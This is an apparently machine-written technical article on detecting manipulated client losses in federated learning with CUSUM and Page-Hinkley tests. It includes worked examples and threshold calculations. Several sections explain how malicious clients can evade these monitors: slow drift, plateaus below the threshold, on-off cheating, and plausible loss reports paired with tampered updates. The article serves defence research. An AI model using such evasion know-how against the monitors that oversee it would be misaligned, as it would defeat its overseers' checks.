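# Detecting manipulated training losses with CUSUM and Page-Hinkley tests, and how slow drift evades them

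## Client loss histories and how they can be manipulated

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results and sends out an improved model for the next round. The server never receives the data, so it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. But it can record each client's training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on that client's data. Cheating may change a client's recorded losses, and the server may be able to detect the change by monitoring them.

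### One round of federated averaging

The most common algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced along with the name federated learning. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of parameters w. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and, for each batch b, changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

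w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ(w; b) is the loss of the model on the batch, ∇ℓ is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the step size. After a fixed number of passes over its data, client k sends back its new parameters wₖ. The server then forms the next model as a weighted average:

new w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where nₖ is the number of training examples on client k and n is the total. Take a model with a single parameter and three clients that hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. If they return 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, the new parameter is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4.

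The averaging formula uses neither loss values nor the sender's identity. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that, because identity is not needed, clients could send their updates through an anonymising network. A server that keeps a loss history for each client gives up that option, because it has to recognise the same client across rounds.

### Where the loss comes from and why a server keeps it

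Training already produces a loss value for each batch, so a client can report its losses with little extra work. In a typical arrangement, shown in the tutorial for the federated learning framework Flower, the client averages its batch losses during local training and returns the average with its new parameters and number of examples. Because the model changes from batch to batch, this average is not the loss of either the model the client received or the one it sends back. In a separate step, the client tests the server's model on held-out local data and returns that loss too. Either series could serve as a loss history, but a monitor should not mix them because they measure different things. The operator must also store each client's values separately, because Flower's *FedAvg* merges all clients' metrics into one weighted average by default.

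Servers usually look at individual clients' losses to speed up training. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, showed that training converges faster if the server favours clients whose data still gives the model a high loss. In their Power-of-Choice method, the server sends the current model to a random set of candidates, asks each for its loss, and picks those with the highest values. In their experiments, this converged up to three times faster than random selection and gave about 10% higher test accuracy. One variant avoids the extra exchange by having clients attach their average training loss to their update. The server stores the latest value from each client, which amounts to a loss history of length one.

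*Oort* (2020), another client-selection system, also ranks clients by training loss, along with their speed, and describes this loss as data that real deployments often already collect. It lets clients with privacy concerns add random noise to the value before sending it, and a monitor would have to tolerate that noise. A few defences keep the full series of losses for security reasons, including the one that Bhaskar, B and V P (2026) propose in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*.

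The length of a client's loss history depends on how often the client takes part in training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) studies cross-silo federated learning, where a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals, take part in every round, so 200 rounds give 200 values per client. With phones, if the server samples a tenth of the clients each round, 200 rounds give only about 20 values per client, which puts any method that needs many observations to detect a small change at a disadvantage.

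### Reported loss and server-measured loss

All the values so far are reported losses. The client computes and sends them, so a malicious client can send any number. To get a server-measured loss, the server tests the client's update on data that the server holds.

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) built a defence in which the server computes the loss of every submitted model on a small trusted dataset of its own. The server then uses a standard clustering algorithm to split the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the models of the low-loss group. It needs no estimate of how many clients are malicious, but its data must resemble what the clients hold, and the method assumes that all clients draw their data from one common distribution. The model from an honest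 hospital with unusual patients could therefore have a high loss on the server's data and be left out of the average.

The same idea is already used at large scale to train language models with volunteers over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes *Gauntlet*, a system that scores participants mainly by how much their contributions improve the loss. Its developers used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, combining the contributions of the 15 best-rated participants in each round. *Covenant-72B* (2026) uses Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. A validator computes the loss on small batches before and after applying a participant's contribution, using both data it assigned to that participant and data it did not. A contribution that helps more on the unassigned data earns a negative score, since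 the participant probably did not train on its assigned data. Ordinary federated learning cannot use this last check, because the server does not know what data a client has.

A client cannot directly set a loss that the server measures, so the loss history is harder to forge, but the client can still influence it through the updates it sends. Measuring the loss requires server computation for every client in every round. It also requires access to individual updates, which some privacy schemes encrypt to hide them from the server.

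### Three manipulations and the traces they leave

The simplest manipulation is a false report, in which the client trains honestly and sends the real update but changes only the loss it reports. The false loss appears in the reported history, but the server-measured history is normal because the update is unaltered.

Such a lie harms the model only if the server uses the number. Under plain federated averaging it does not. In the example with three clients above, the first could report a loss of 5 instead of 0.5 and the new parameter would still be 1.4. (The example count is another matter. Clients usually report that too, and an inflated count does shift the average, but it leaves no mark on a loss history.)

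A false loss report can do damage once the loss affects training. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) tested two methods that give more weight to clients with high loss, for the sake of fairness: AFL, which optimises for the worst-off client, and the milder q-FedAvg. A single client, which held the records of people with doctorates in a standard benchmark dataset, added a constant to its loss. The accuracy of both methods fell close to that of a model trained on this client's data alone, which is the worst that such an attack can achieve. Adding a constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so only the reported loss was false. In a second experiment, the client multiplied its loss function by a constant, which hurt every method that does not normalise gradients. This also multiplied the gradient, so the update itself was corrupt and the damage no longer depended on the server using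 the reported loss.

Selection by loss has the same weakness, because under Power-of-Choice a client that exaggerates its loss gets picked more often. *Oort* acknowledges that clients may "report arbitrarily high training loss intentionally", so it caps each client's score, for instance at the 95th percentile, and limits how many rounds one client may serve. Under the cap, a huge exaggeration raises a client's score no more than a moderate one, so an attacker has a reason to exaggerate only moderately.

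In the second manipulation, the client trains on corrupted data. The standard example is label flipping, in which the attacker replaces label c with C − c − 1, where C is the number of classes. With ten handwritten digits, every 3 becomes a 6 and every 0 becomes a 9. If the client reports its loss truthfully, the flipping should be visible in its loss history. The model it receives each round has learned mostly from correct labels, so it gets the flipped examples wrong and local training starts from a high loss. Local training lowers that loss, but averaging with the other clients undoes much of the effect before the next round. The server-measured loss should also rise, because a model that has learned wrong labels does worse on clean data. But the data attacks in the benchmark study *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) include backdoors, which train the model to behave normally except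 on inputs that carry a hidden trigger. A server whose test data lack the trigger may measure an ordinary loss.

The third manipulation pairs a corrupted update with a plausible loss. The client trains honestly and records its true loss, then tampers with the parameters before sending them, for example by reversing the sign of every change. It reports the true loss or any other plausible value, so the reported history contains no trace of the tampering for a statistical method to find. A loss measured by the server will usually expose a crude sign reversal, but more careful attacks are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues list several that keep the malicious update within the normal spread of honest ones, and such an update will probably not change the measured loss much in any one round.

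An attacker can also combine false losses with manipulated updates. Parsa and colleagues tried this against their own defence, which learns each client's weight from its reported loss and from how well its update agrees with the others. The malicious clients sent reversed updates and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average, to look like good contributors. The defence still drove their weights to zero, only a few rounds later than it did without the false losses. It could do so because it also used the updates; the reported losses alone were well inside the normal range.

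Monitoring reported losses can therefore catch an attacker who needs to change the reported loss because client selection or weighting depends on it. It can also catch corrupted data on a client whose software still reports truthfully, such as when someone has altered a hospital's labels without the hospital's knowledge. But an attacker who controls the software and only wants to damage the model can avoid detection by reporting a normal loss history.

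### Four shapes over time

When a manipulation leaves a trace, the shape of the trace determines how hard it is to find. Suppose that a client's loss has a baseline of 0.50, the value expected when nothing is wrong, and that honest values scatter around it with a standard deviation σ of 0.10. A constant baseline is a simplification, because real losses fall as training proceeds. The table omits the scatter, and the manipulation begins in round 3.

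| Shape | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Slow drift | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Drift to a plateau | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| On-off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A jump immediately raises the loss to a new level, here 2σ above the baseline, and keeps it there. Slow drift adds a small amount ρ, here 0.1σ, each round without stopping. Drift to a plateau grows the same way but stops at a level the attacker considers safe, here 0.3σ. An on-off manipulation alternates between cheating and honest rounds, perhaps to let suspicion fade. An attacker who wants to look better than it is would lower the loss in the same patterns.

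The slow drift in the table does not reach the height of the jump until round 22. Over those 20 manipulated rounds, the jump raises the loss by a total of 40σ and the drift by 21σ. If the attacker's influence grows in proportion to the excess loss, the drift gives it about half the influence it could have gained from the jump in that time.

The slow drift and the plateau are harder to detect than the jump, at least for a server that judges each round separately. If the server raises an alarm whenever a loss lies more than 3σ above the baseline, and the scatter is independent and normally distributed, the jump triggers an alarm after about 6 rounds on average. The slow drift has a better than even chance of going unnoticed for 18 rounds. The plateau goes unnoticed for about 290 rounds on average, which is not very different from the 740 or so that an honest client goes before a false alarm.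 The server could lower its limit, but false alarms are already a nuisance. With 100 honest clients in every round, one of them triggers an alarm about every seven rounds.

An excess of 0.3σ means little in one round but a good deal if it persists for a hundred, so a detector should add up the evidence across rounds. CUSUM sums the deviations above the baseline, less a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The closely related Page-Hinkley test works in a similar way. To be useful here, such a detector would have to catch all four shapes soon enough to matter, with a false-alarm rate that a server with many honest clients can tolerate. No published study appears to have tested either detector on the loss histories of individual clients, so the evidence has to come from detection theory, federated-learning experiments with other detectors, and industrial control,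 where engineers have studied patient attackers for longer.

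## How CUSUM and Page-Hinkley work, and what a threshold costs

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence across rounds by scoring each loss and comparing the total score with a limit. E. S. Page introduced it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) to monitor the quality of industrial output.

### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

Let q₀ be the probability density of honest losses and q₁ that of manipulated ones. The score of a loss x is its log-likelihood ratio, log(q₁(x)/q₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely under q₁ than under q₀ and negative if it is less likely. If the rounds are independent, the log-likelihood ratio of a series of losses is the sum of their scores.

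For normal distributions the score takes a simple form. If a manipulation moves the mean from μ₀ to μ₁ and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, then

log(q₁(x)/q₀(x)) = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2)

Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, give the same expression for several variables at once. For a single loss, the expression multiplies a constant by the loss's distance above the midpoint between the honest and manipulated levels. With a baseline of 0.50, a σ of 0.10 and a suspected manipulated level of 0.60, the midpoint is 0.55. A loss of 0.64 lies 0.09 above it and scores 0.9, which means a manipulated client is about 2.5 times as likely as an honest one to produce that loss.

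A server that knew when the manipulation began could add up the scores from that round onward. Since it does not know, CUSUM considers every possible starting round and keeps the largest total. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, define the procedure in this way. The alarm comes in the first round t in which

max over j of Σᵢ₌ⱼ,…,ₜ log(q₁(xᵢ)/q₀(xᵢ))

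reaches the threshold.

The server does not have to repeat this search every round. As long as the best total so far is positive, adding the new score to it beats starting afresh. Once the total falls below zero, the past only weakens the case, and the server does better to drop it. One stored number per client is therefore enough. After division by the constant factor, the rule becomes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k)

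where S₀ = 0 and the alarm comes when S_t exceeds the threshold h. The allowance k is the distance from the baseline to the midpoint, which is half the shift that the operator most wants to catch. It is convenient to state k and h in multiples of σ, and a common choice, k = 0.5, targets a shift of 1σ.

This sum reacts only to losses that are too high. To catch a client that reports losses that are too low, the server runs a second sum with the signs of x_t and the baseline reversed.

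### Ten rounds by hand

The series below has a baseline of 0.50 and a σ of 0.10. From round 5, a manipulation raises the average loss to 0.70, a jump of 2σ. The detector uses k = 0.5σ = 0.05 and h = 4σ = 0.40.

| Round | Loss | Loss − 0.55 | CUSUM sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
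| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.51 (alarm) |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The alarm comes in round 8, the fourth manipulated round. A server that checked each round separately against a 3σ threshold, a loss of 0.80, would not have raised an alarm in any of the ten rounds.

The reset at zero matters more than this short example suggests. Without it, the sum would fall by an average of 0.05 per honest round, reaching about −5.0 after 100 rounds. After the jump, the sum would rise by an average of 0.15 per round, so the attacker could manipulate its losses for about 33 rounds before the sum returned to zero.

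The sum also indicates when the manipulation began. It was last zero in round 4, so round 5 is the most likely start. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which applies a detector of this type to wireless data, uses the same idea to decide which past observations are still relevant. A federated server could use the estimate to identify which of a client's earlier updates to distrust.

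### Page-Hinkley's running mean

CUSUM needs a baseline from somewhere, such as a stretch of rounds that the operator trusts. The Page-Hinkley test estimates it from the monitored series itself, as the mean x̄_t of all losses up to and including round t. It then tracks a cumulative sum m_t and the lowest value M_t that this sum has reached:

m_t = m_(t−1) + x_t − x̄_t − δ

M_t = min(m₁, …, m_t)

The test raises an alarm when m_t − M_t exceeds λ. The parameter δ corresponds to CUSUM's allowance k, and λ to its threshold h. *NOMAD* (2025), a method for managing prediction models on data streams, runs this test on a model's errors to decide when the model needs adapting.

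The running minimum does the same job as CUSUM's reset, because the gap between m_t and M_t returns to zero whenever m_t reaches a new low. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that the two forms are mathematically equivalent if they use the same baseline. They trace the two names to different literatures. Quality-control engineers cite Page and say CUSUM, while machine-learning researchers say Page-Hinkley, after David Hinkley's later work on the method. The drift-detection library Menelaus lists his *Inference about the change-point from cumulative sum tests* (1971) among its references.

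The running mean does make a difference, as the same ten losses show when δ is 0.05 and λ is 0.40:

| Round | Loss | Running mean | m | M | m − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.460 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.515 | −0.045 | −0.050 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.517 | −0.092 | −0.092 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.490 | −0.222 | −0.222 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.520 | −0.152 | −0.222 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.555 | −0.027 | −0.222 | 0.195 |
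| 7 | 0.58 | 0.559 | −0.055 | −0.222 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.584 | 0.071 | −0.222 | 0.293 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.596 | 0.115 | −0.222 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.607 | 0.168 | −0.222 | 0.390 |

After ten rounds the gap is just below the threshold. A loss of 0.70 in round 11 would raise it to 0.42 and trigger the alarm, three rounds later than CUSUM. By round 10 the manipulated losses have raised the running mean from 0.49 to 0.61, so the detector's baseline now includes more than half of the jump.

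Part of the problem is that x̄_t already includes the loss being tested. *A Predictive Approach To Enhance Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) instead compares each value with the mean of the previous rounds, and Franck and colleagues also consider this lag more reasonable. On the ten losses above, this variant reaches 0.44 and raises the alarm in round 9.

The running mean's lag does not help when a client has a short history. Suppose a client's loss jumps by 1σ and stays there, with δ at 0.5σ and λ at 4σ. The running mean climbs towards the new level, and once it has covered half the distance, the test statistic on average stops growing. If we ignore scatter, the standard test reaches its threshold only if at least 22 honest rounds came before the jump. A hospital that takes part in every round soon has that many, but a phone that takes part in only 20 rounds never will. After several hundred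 honest rounds, a jump barely moves the mean and Page-Hinkley behaves much like CUSUM, though a slow drift gives the mean more time to follow.

### The fading factor and the default settings

Some software adds a fading factor α, slightly below 1, that shrinks old evidence. The documentation for scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley*, from a Python library since merged into River, says that it weights "the observed value and the mean". Franck and colleagues found it unclear how such a factor would enter the test. The code for *Page-Hinkley Test for Change Detection*, an R version of the scikit-multiflow detector, settles the matter. It first updates the running mean, with no fading at all, and then computes

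S_t = max(0, αS_(t−1) + x_t − x̄_t − δ)

so α multiplies only the previous sum. Setting α to 1 restores the ordinary test, as *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes for its own two-sided version.

Fading limits how large the sum can grow. If the loss exceeds the running mean plus δ by a constant e, the sum levels off at e/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 that limit is 10e, so an excess below 0.4σ cannot bring the sum to 4σ, however long it lasts, unless random scatter in the losses adds to it. With scikit-multiflow's default α of 0.9999, the limit is 10,000e.

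The other defaults, δ = 0.005, λ = 50 and a minimum of 30 observations before the first alarm, are less suitable for a loss history. Both δ and λ are in the raw units of the data, so for a loss with a σ of 0.10, λ = 50 equals 500σ. Even against a fixed baseline and without fading, a manipulation that raised the loss by 0.20 would go undetected for more than 250 rounds, and the running mean would lengthen the delay. A phone with 20 recorded losses would never reach the minimum number of observations.

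On data with a larger scale, the same defaults can produce false alarms. An example in the documentation for CapyMOA's *PageHinkley*, which has the same default values, runs the detector on 2,000 random numbers whose average jumps once, from 0.5 to 5.5, at position 999. The detector reports a change at position 1014 and another at 1685, where the average did not change. The numbers after the jump have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so an allowance of 0.005 removes almost none of the scatter from the sum, and the sum can reach the threshold by chance.

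*Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that a poor choice of δ can cause frequent false alarms or missed changes. Franck and colleagues observe that the machine-learning literature on these tests hardly discusses the scatter, σ, of the monitored series. Without an estimate of σ, an operator cannot tell whether a threshold of 50 is strict or lax.

### How long until an alarm

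Two averages measure a detector's performance at given settings. The in-control average run length, ARL0, is the average number of rounds before a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the average number of rounds between the start of a manipulation and the alarm. Raising the threshold h increases both, so the server gets fewer false alarms but detects manipulation later.

A standard approximation, which Chen and colleagues credit to David Siegmund's *Sequential Analysis* (1985), gives both quantities for a CUSUM that starts at zero. With shifts, k and h in units of σ, it reads

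ARL = (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166. When the shift equals k, Δ is zero and the formula becomes ARL = b².

The derivation replaces the sum with a continuous random path that drifts by Δ per round, has a variance of 1 per round and cannot go below zero. Let T(y) be the average time the path takes to reach b from height y. Then T satisfies ½T″ + ΔT′ = −1, with T(b) = 0 at the threshold and T′(0) = 0 at the floor. Solving for T(0) gives the formula. The extra 1.166 corrects for the fact that a real sum moves in steps and overshoots both the threshold and the floor.

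With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an honest client has Δ = −0.5 and b = 5.166, so ARL0 is (175.2 − 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or 338 rounds. For a shift of 1σ, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives 8.3 rounds. Each cell in the table shows the value from Siegmund's formula first, then the value that the software company SAS publishes in the manual for its quality-control software.

| h (k = 0.5) | ARL0 | Delay at 0.25σ | Delay at 0.5σ | Delay at 1σ | Delay at 2σ |
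|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 / 335 | 77 / 77 | 27 / 27 | 8.3 / 8.4 | 3.2 / 3.3 |
| 5 | 938 / 931 | 142 / 142 | 38 / 38 | 10.3 / 10.4 | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,573 / 2,553 | 251 / 251 | 51 / 51 | 12.3 / 12.4 | 4.6 / 4.7 |

In the false-alarm column, the formula and the simulation differ by less than 1%. The formula is less accurate for large shifts, where the alarm comes after only a few steps. For a shift of 3.5σ, it gives 1.50 rounds, while the simulation by Chen and colleagues gives 1.73, a larger error than the 2% maximum they report.

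The delay depends heavily on whether the shift is larger or smaller than k. At 1σ the sum gains 0.5σ in an average round, so it needs about eight rounds to reach 4σ, and each further unit of h adds about two more. At 0.25σ the sum still tends to fall, because the allowance subtracts more than the manipulation adds. An alarm then requires a chance run of high losses, and the wait grows exponentially with h. Raising h from 4 to 6 adds 4 rounds to the delay at 1σ and 174 rounds at 0.25σ.

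These values assume a known, fixed baseline, so for Page-Hinkley they are only a guide to what happens after a long honest history.

The formula also allows a fair comparison between the CUSUM and the 3σ limit on single rounds. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, the CUSUM matches that limit's ARL0 of about 740. It then detects a lasting shift of 0.3σ in about 92 rounds instead of 290, a 1σ shift in 10 instead of 44, and a 2σ shift in 4 instead of 6. The single-round limit is faster only for very large shifts. For a 3σ shift, it needs 2 rounds on average and the CUSUM about 2.5. A server could run both, but this would cause some additional false alarms.

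The time to a false alarm and the detection delay both vary widely around their averages. Chen and colleagues simulated a chart equivalent to a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, and the time to a false alarm averaged 198 rounds with a standard deviation of 196. This fits an exponential distribution, in which a false alarm is about equally likely in every round. At an ARL0 of 335, about 45% of honest clients would therefore trigger at least one false alarm within 200 rounds of training. In the same simulations, a 1σ shift took 7.3 rounds to detect on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2.

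A server that also watches for losses that are too low pays a little more. The documentation for SAS's *CUSUMARL Function* combines the two sums with the rule

1/ARL = 1/ARL₊ + 1/ARL₋

where ARL₊ and ARL₋ belong to the upper and the lower sum. With h = 4, ARL0 falls from 335 to 168. Raising h to about 4.7 restores it, and the delay at 1σ grows by a little over one round. Two-sided monitoring is therefore cheap, and it makes sense wherever a client could gain from looking better than it is.

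The sum's starting value also affects the delay. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* reproduces 1982 results by James Lucas and Ronald Crosier, who tried starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 4, this cut the delay at 1σ from 8.4 rounds to 5.3 and lowered ARL0 from 168 to 149. A server could use this head start for clients that have just joined. It helps only against clients that cheat from the beginning, because an honest client's sums soon fall back towards zero.

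### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Could a cleverer detector achieve shorter delays with the same number of false alarms? The answer depends on how one measures delay, because the delay varies with the losses that came before the manipulation. If the sum happens to be at 3σ when cheating starts, the alarm will come sooner than if it is at zero. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by the worst case. Ramtin and colleagues write his criterion as

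d(T) = sup_t ess sup E_t[(T − t + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, x_(t−1)]

Here T is the round of the alarm, t is the round in which the manipulation starts, and E_t is the average over what happens from then on. The superscript plus means negative values count as zero. The two suprema give the worst case over the starting round and the possible histories before it. Lorden's problem is to find the detector with the smallest d(T) among those whose ARL0 is at least γ.

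George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM solves this problem exactly. For any γ, if CUSUM's threshold makes ARL0 equal to γ, no other detector with an ARL0 of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay. The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves the sum at zero, so the delays in the table above are already worst-case averages.

The theorem assumes that losses are independent from round to round and that the server knows both distributions, q₀ and q₁. In practice the server has to guess q₁. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is optimal against a lasting shift of exactly 1σ, but a different k does better for other shifts. An operator who worries about small shifts gains from a lower k. With k = 0.25 and h = 6.52, Siegmund's formula again gives an ARL0 of about 335. The delay falls from 77 rounds to 59 at 0.25σ and from 27 to 23 at 0.5σ, but rises from 8.4 to 9.4 at 1σ.

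Lorden also found how the best possible delay grows as false alarms become rarer. For large γ it approaches

log γ / D(q₁‖q₀)

where log is the natural logarithm and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of a manipulated loss:

D(q₁‖q₀) = E[log(q₁(X)/q₀(X))], with X drawn from q₁

The divergence measures how much evidence one manipulated round provides on average, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The total evidence has to reach roughly log γ before the alarm, so the delay is about log γ divided by the divergence. For normal losses whose mean shifts by s standard deviations, the divergence is s²/2 and the delay is about 2 log γ / s². Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay, even with the best allowance for that shift.

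At realistic values of γ, the law is only a rough guide. For a 1σ shift, it predicts a detection delay of 11.6 rounds at γ = 335, where the true value is 8.4, and 23.0 rounds at γ = 100,000, where the calculated value is 19.6. More importantly, the law assumes that the shift stays fixed as γ grows, but an attacker who knows γ has no reason to keep it fixed.

### A hundred clients

False alarms add up across clients. With an ARL0 of 338, an honest client causes one false alarm per 338 rounds on average if the server resets the client's sum after each alarm. A hundred honest clients that take part in every round therefore cause 100/338, or about 0.3, false alarms per round, which is about one every three rounds. This average holds even if the clients are not independent. If a difficult round raises many losses at once, the alarms come in bursts, but each client still averages one per 338 rounds.

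Whether that is tolerable depends on how the server responds to an alarm. If it discards only one update per alarm, it loses just 0.3% of honest updates, but an attacker at a 1σ shift triggers an alarm only about every eight rounds and gets the other seven updates accepted. If the server instead expels a client at its first alarm, it soon removes the attacker, but it also expels about 45 of the 100 honest clients within 200 rounds.

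A server that wants to expel clients therefore needs a much higher threshold. To see only one false alarm per 1,000 rounds among 100 clients, it needs an ARL0 of 100,000 for each. Siegmund's formula puts the required threshold at about h = 9.65 for k = 0.5. A training run of 200 rounds would then have about one chance in five of producing any false alarm at all. The calculated delays grow as follows:

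| Lasting shift | Delay at h = 4 (ARL0 338) | Delay at h = 9.65 (ARL0 about 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 77 | 1,730 |
| 0.5σ | 27 | 117 |
| 1σ | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| 2σ | 3.2 | 7.0 |

For jumps of 1σ or more, cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of almost 300 little more than doubles the delay. Each further tenfold increase in the number of clients would add fewer than five rounds to the delay at 1σ. Large federations therefore don't make jumps much harder to catch, provided that each client takes part often enough. The delay counts only the rounds in which a client takes part, so a phone that joins one round in ten would need nearly 200 rounds of training before an alarm at 1σ.

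Small shifts take much longer to detect. At 0.5σ, the 117-round delay would be more than half of a 200-round training run. At 0.25σ, the run would almost certainly end before the alarm, and a tenfold increase in clients would roughly triple the delay. A lower allowance would shorten these delays too, but by Lorden's law even the best allowance would need several hundred rounds to detect a 0.25σ shift.

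All these thresholds assume that the baseline is right. If an honest client's losses lie 0.25σ above the server's baseline, the test can't distinguish them from losses manipulated by that amount. At h = 9.65, this client would cause a false alarm every 1,730 rounds instead of every 100,000. In the running example, 0.25σ is a loss of only 0.025. If the baselines for all 100 clients were too low by this much, the server would see a false alarm about every 17 rounds instead of every 1,000.

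The losses also have to be independent from round to round. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* reports about ten times too many alarms when a Page-Hinkley detector was applied to every sample of its data, in which neighbouring values resemble each other. The paper instead averages the data in blocks of 100 samples before running the detector, and chooses the threshold by trial on 20 recordings without any change rather than from a formula. A federated server can also choose its threshold by trial if it has enough honest loss histories, but averaging over blocks of 100 rounds would leave it with two values per client in a training run of 200 rounds.

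## Making a training loss fit for monitoring

The run lengths calculated so far assume a series that scatters around a constant mean, with a known standard deviation and no dependence between successive rounds. Control charts traditionally rest on such assumptions, and *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* adds that the observations should be normally distributed. A training loss violates all of them. It falls as the model learns, its scatter tends to shrink as it falls, and a client that trains on the same data every round is likely to have similar errors in neighbouring rounds. Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023) report the same difficulty with model updates in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*. These updates are intermediate values of an optimisation algorithm, and no convincing probability model describes them. The server therefore has to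 turn the losses into a series that fits the assumptions better before it runs CUSUM.

### Removing the trend

A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Suppose that training lowers an honest client's loss from there to 0.3 along the curve

loss in round t = 0.3 + 2.0 × exp(−t/40)

with a scatter of σ = 0.10. The server uses the mean of the first ten rounds, 2.05, as a fixed baseline and starts monitoring in round 11 with k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ. If the losses follow the curve exactly, the downward sum passes the threshold in round 13. Every honest client would set off an alarm almost at once.

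The upward sum has the opposite fault: it misses large increases. By round 100 the honest loss is 0.46, so a client that adds 1.00, a jump of 10σ, reports 1.46. This is still far below the baseline, so the sum stays at zero. Near the end of a 200-round run, the client could add 1.7 without being detected.

The server can remove the trend by subtracting a fitted curve, by taking differences between rounds, or by subtracting the median loss of all clients in the same round. These remedies preserve different parts of a manipulation:

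| Monitored series | Jump of 0.20 | Drift of 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minus a curve fitted once | 0.20 in every round | grows by 0.01 per round |
| Loss minus a curve refitted every round | shrinks as the curve adapts | largely disappears |
| Difference from the previous round | 0.20 once, then 0 | 0.01 in every round |
| Loss minus the median of all clients | 0.20 in every round | grows by 0.01 per round |

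Fitting the curve once, to early rounds that the operator trusts, leaves both manipulations intact. But the curve extrapolates poorly, because early rounds contain little information about where the loss will level off. Even if the decay rate of 40 rounds were known exactly, a fit to the first 50 rounds would predict the loss in round 200 with a standard error of about 0.04, or 0.4σ. By Siegmund's formula, a prediction that is too low by that much reduces the average time to a false alarm from 338 rounds to about 36.

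Refitting the curve every round reduces this error but lets manipulated losses shape the curve. Around round 50 the honest loss falls by 0.014 per round. If an attacker adds 0.01 per round, the manipulated loss still falls, but more slowly, and the refitted curve mostly follows it.

Taking differences between consecutive losses removes nearly all of the trend without any fitting, but it also removes most of the persistent signal that CUSUM accumulates. A lasting jump shows up in only one round. A drift of 0.01 per round becomes a constant excess of 0.01, while the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.14 because each difference contains the noise of two losses. An allowance of half the new standard deviation is 0.07, seven times the drift. Lowering the allowance to zero does not help either, because the differences between round s and round t add up to the loss in round t minus the loss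 in round s, so the sum compares only two losses regardless of how many rounds lie between them.

The median of all clients is the best of these baselines when many clients take part. Suppose five clients have losses of 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.95 and 1.07 in round 50, and the last one is manipulated. The median is 0.88, so the manipulated client's residual is 0.19. In round 51 a poor global model raises everyone's loss, to 0.93, 1.05, 0.99, 1.04 and 1.22. A curve fitted to one client's history could not have predicted this rise, but the median rises too, to 1.04, and the residual barely changes, to 0.18.

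Subtracting the median adds a little noise. With 100 clients, the residual's standard deviation is less than 1% higher than that of the loss. With five clients, each compared with the median of the other four, it is about 14% higher. Subtracting the mean would add slightly less noise, but a single client among 100 that reported a loss of 10 could shift the mean by about 0.10, which is one σ.

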